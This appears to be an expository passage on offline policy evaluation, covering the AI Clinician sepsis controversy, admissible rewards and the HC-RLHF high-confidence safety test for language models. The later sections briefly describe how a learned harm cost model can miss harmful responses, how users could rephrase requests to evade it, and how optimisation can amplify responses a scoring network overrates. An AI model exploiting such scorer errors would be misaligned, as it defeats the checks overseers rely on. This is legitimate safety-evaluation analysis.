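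Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argue that the evaluation lowers the doctors' score when very sick patients die despite correct treatment, but doesn't lower the score of a policy that would have treated those patients differently. With enough data, importance weighting would correct this by giving large weights to the few very sick patients who were treated as the policy advises. If the batch contains no such patients, the estimate leaves out the hardest cases.

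They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In one example, it recommended no treatment during several hours when a patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) interprets the criticism by Jeter and colleagues to mean that a learner may favor rarely tried treatments for severely ill patients because the common ones have consistently poor results. Gottesman and colleagues saw this pattern in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

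The AI Clinician's paper also presented as evidence the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that this pattern appears even for bad policies. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. All three curves were lowest near a gap of zero, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap when the recommended dose is zero. Most of the nonzero dose levels were so small compared with the largest doses that the other two policies gave nearly the same curve.

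### The reply

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. They objected that the other team had used its own model and a much smaller group of patients, so its results could not show whether the original results were reproducible. They also rejected the use of a single patient's chart as evidence. These are fair objections to the retrained model, but they do not affect the argument about the original evaluation.

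They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefits from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This rules out a simple preference for untreated patients, but the patients whose treatment matched the policy may still differ from the rest in other ways.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. That is a low standard for a sequence of decisions. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of four steps, one patient in 160,000 receives it at all four. The two databases together contain about 96,000 admissions.

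To check their model of the patients, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million trajectories under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This agreement shows that the model reproduces the results of common treatments, but the learned policy's value depends on treatments that doctors chose less often.

They defended their focus on survival by citing trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but led to worse long-term survival. They accepted that four-hour steps were coarse, a problem Jeter and colleagues had illustrated. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the average may look normal. The learner could then conclude that patients with normal blood pressure benefit from vasopressors.

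### Sepsis studies since then

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, gave advice on learning safely from patient records. The basic set-up still changed little. According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), this line of research has consistently used the same data, 25 actions and 18 steps, although newer studies usually describe patients with continuous measurements instead of a fixed list of states.

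The length of the steps has received more attention. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that policies learned with steps of one or two hours performed best overall in one of its set-ups, but that the pattern changed with the learning method. Shorter steps record faster changes in a patient's condition but lengthen the trajectory. With one-hour steps, 72 hours of treatment contain 72 decisions, so the importance weight is a product of 72 ratios.

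Retrospective tests can also miss errors caused by dividing records into fixed time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes policies that worked well on a fixed schedule but badly when the time between decisions varied. Evaluating them on records with the same fixed schedule did not reveal this weakness. These results come from simulations, so they show that the problem can occur but not how much it affects sepsis policies.

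Another study, OVISS, considered only when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors. In validation data from 10,217 patients, its rule would have started the drug in 87%, whereas doctors started it in 31%. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, the researchers used self-normalised weights to compare the rule with a policy trained to copy the doctors. The estimated gain was 31, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. At least 56% of the patients must have been treated differently from the rule at some point, so this estimate also depends heavily on a minority of patients.

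*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluates language models' treatment choices on data from past patients, using a model to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. The study reports each policy's effective sample size but warns that it can be misleading. If the policy under test is the estimated doctors' policy itself, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 500 patients, however inaccurate the estimate is. The study's bootstrap keeps the fitted models fixed, so its intervals omit the uncertainty from fitting them.

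None of these studies used a learned policy to direct patients' treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) came closer to practice by giving AI advice to critical care physicians and comparing their decisions with experts' ratings. But these decisions were for test cases, and the estimated benefit of the recommended treatments still came from past records.

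### Choosing a reward that the records can evaluate

One response to such weak evidence is to consider only rewards for which the batch supports a confident estimate, as Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) propose in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation*.

They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as survival and normal blood pressure. A policy's value is then w·μ, where w lists the weights and μ lists the policy's expected total for each feature. The analyst estimates μ by importance sampling and computes confidence bounds for each feature. The lower bound on the value uses the lower bound for features with positive weights and the upper bound for those with negative weights. A reward is evaluable if, for every policy under consideration,

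lower bound on the value ≥ (1 − Δ) · estimated value,

where Δ is the largest relative drop the analyst will accept. To be admissible, a reward must also keep policies reasonably close to past behaviour.

For example, suppose a policy's estimated survival rate is 0.80 with a lower bound of 0.50, and its estimated share of time with normal blood pressure is 0.70 with a lower bound of 0.65. With Δ = 0.1, a reward based only on blood pressure passes because 0.65 is above 0.63, but one based only on survival fails because 0.50 is below 0.72. A weighted average of the two passes only if survival's weight is at most about 0.08.

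An analyst can therefore use the method to find which goals the records can support, which is useful when several rewards are medically reasonable. But the method can favour a goal because that goal is easy to measure. The trials cited in the AI Clinician dispute show the danger, since a policy could reliably improve blood pressure and still cause more deaths. If the goal is survival and its bound is too loose, it may be better to conclude that the batch can't justify a change.

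### A safety test for language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a network to score the preferred response higher. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train two scoring networks, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. The second is called the cost model. For a prompt x, it predicts that people will judge response y₁ more harmful than y₂ with probability

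1 / (1 + exp( −[C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)] )),

where C is the cost. The method, HC-RLHF, follows the same plan as High-Confidence Policy Improvement, with a deliberately strict limit on cost during the search and a final test on prompts it set aside. If C̄ is the average cost on m test prompts and S is the standard deviation, the candidate model passes when

C̄ + t·S/√m ≤ τ,

where τ is the permitted average cost. This is an upper bound because lower costs are better.

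The test needs no importance weights because the candidate model can answer the test prompts itself, and the cost model can score the responses immediately, without any user seeing them. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 2% of the standard deviation.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To measure the failure rate, they ran it 30 times on the smallest model with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. This would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent, but they resampled the same data. With no unsafe candidates, the experiment also couldn't show whether the test would reject one.

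In a second experiment, they tried five limits on cost, from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF, the earlier method it builds on, missed the two strictest. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

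### What the cost bound leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average cost, so a model can pass even if some of its responses are harmful. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model classed 1–3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful.

It is also unclear what the limit means. The formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would not change how well the costs fit people's judgements, but it could make a passing model fail. Safe RLHF addresses this with extra training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so the comparisons do not determine which responses have a cost of 0.

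A larger problem is that the cost model may be wrong. The search and the test both use it, the search to find low-cost responses and the test to score them. Testing on new prompts protects against overfitting to the old ones, but not against a type of harmful response to which the model always assigns too low a cost.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts before and after deployment. That mix could change if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection or if harmful requests become more common. The fallback also differs from the hospital case because the original model, which the developer returns to if the candidate fails, may not meet the limit.

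### What the comparisons cover

The scoring networks learn from comparisons between particular responses, and a newly trained model may write very different ones. Its scores are then extrapolations, like a neural network's value estimates for actions missing from a batch. Developers usually limit the problem by penalising the new model for moving away from a reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

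where r is the helpfulness score, KL measures the difference between the two models' response probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective exactly multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β).

That factor can make a rare error common. Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad response once in 100,000 attempts, and the scoring network overrates it by 12 points compared with all other responses. The new model gives that response 62% of the time with β = 1 and 0.4% of the time with β = 2, but the larger penalty also limits real improvements. The penalty serves the same purpose as keeping a treatment policy close to what doctors do, and has the same drawback.

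### The two cases compared

| | Sepsis records | Language-model safety test |
|---|---|---|
| What the data contain | Measurements, doses and survival | Prompts and people's comparisons of responses |
| Decisions per trajectory | Up to 18 | One response, treated as a single action |
| Behaviour probabilities | Unknown, so the analyst estimates them | Computable, but not needed |
| Source of the candidate's results | Reweighted results of the doctors' treatments | New responses, scored by the cost model |
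| Main source of error | Too few matching patients, and hidden causes | Errors in the cost model |

The hospital records the outcome that matters but cannot observe what the candidate policy would have done, while the language model developer can observe the candidate's responses but has only a prediction of how people would judge them. The developer's missing evidence is easier to get, because people can rate a sample of responses before release. A hospital would have to treat patients with the new policy to get equivalent evidence.

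The developer's advantage disappears if the goal is to learn from logged conversations with an older model, for example whether users would return more often. The developer can generate new responses with the candidate, but the logs don't record how past users would have reacted to them. Importance weights are then necessary, and the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its words or parts of words. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the old model to choose each of 200 such pieces, the weight of the response is about 190 million. Although the probabilities are known exactly, as in the advertising simulation, the batch would contain almost no information about such a candidate.
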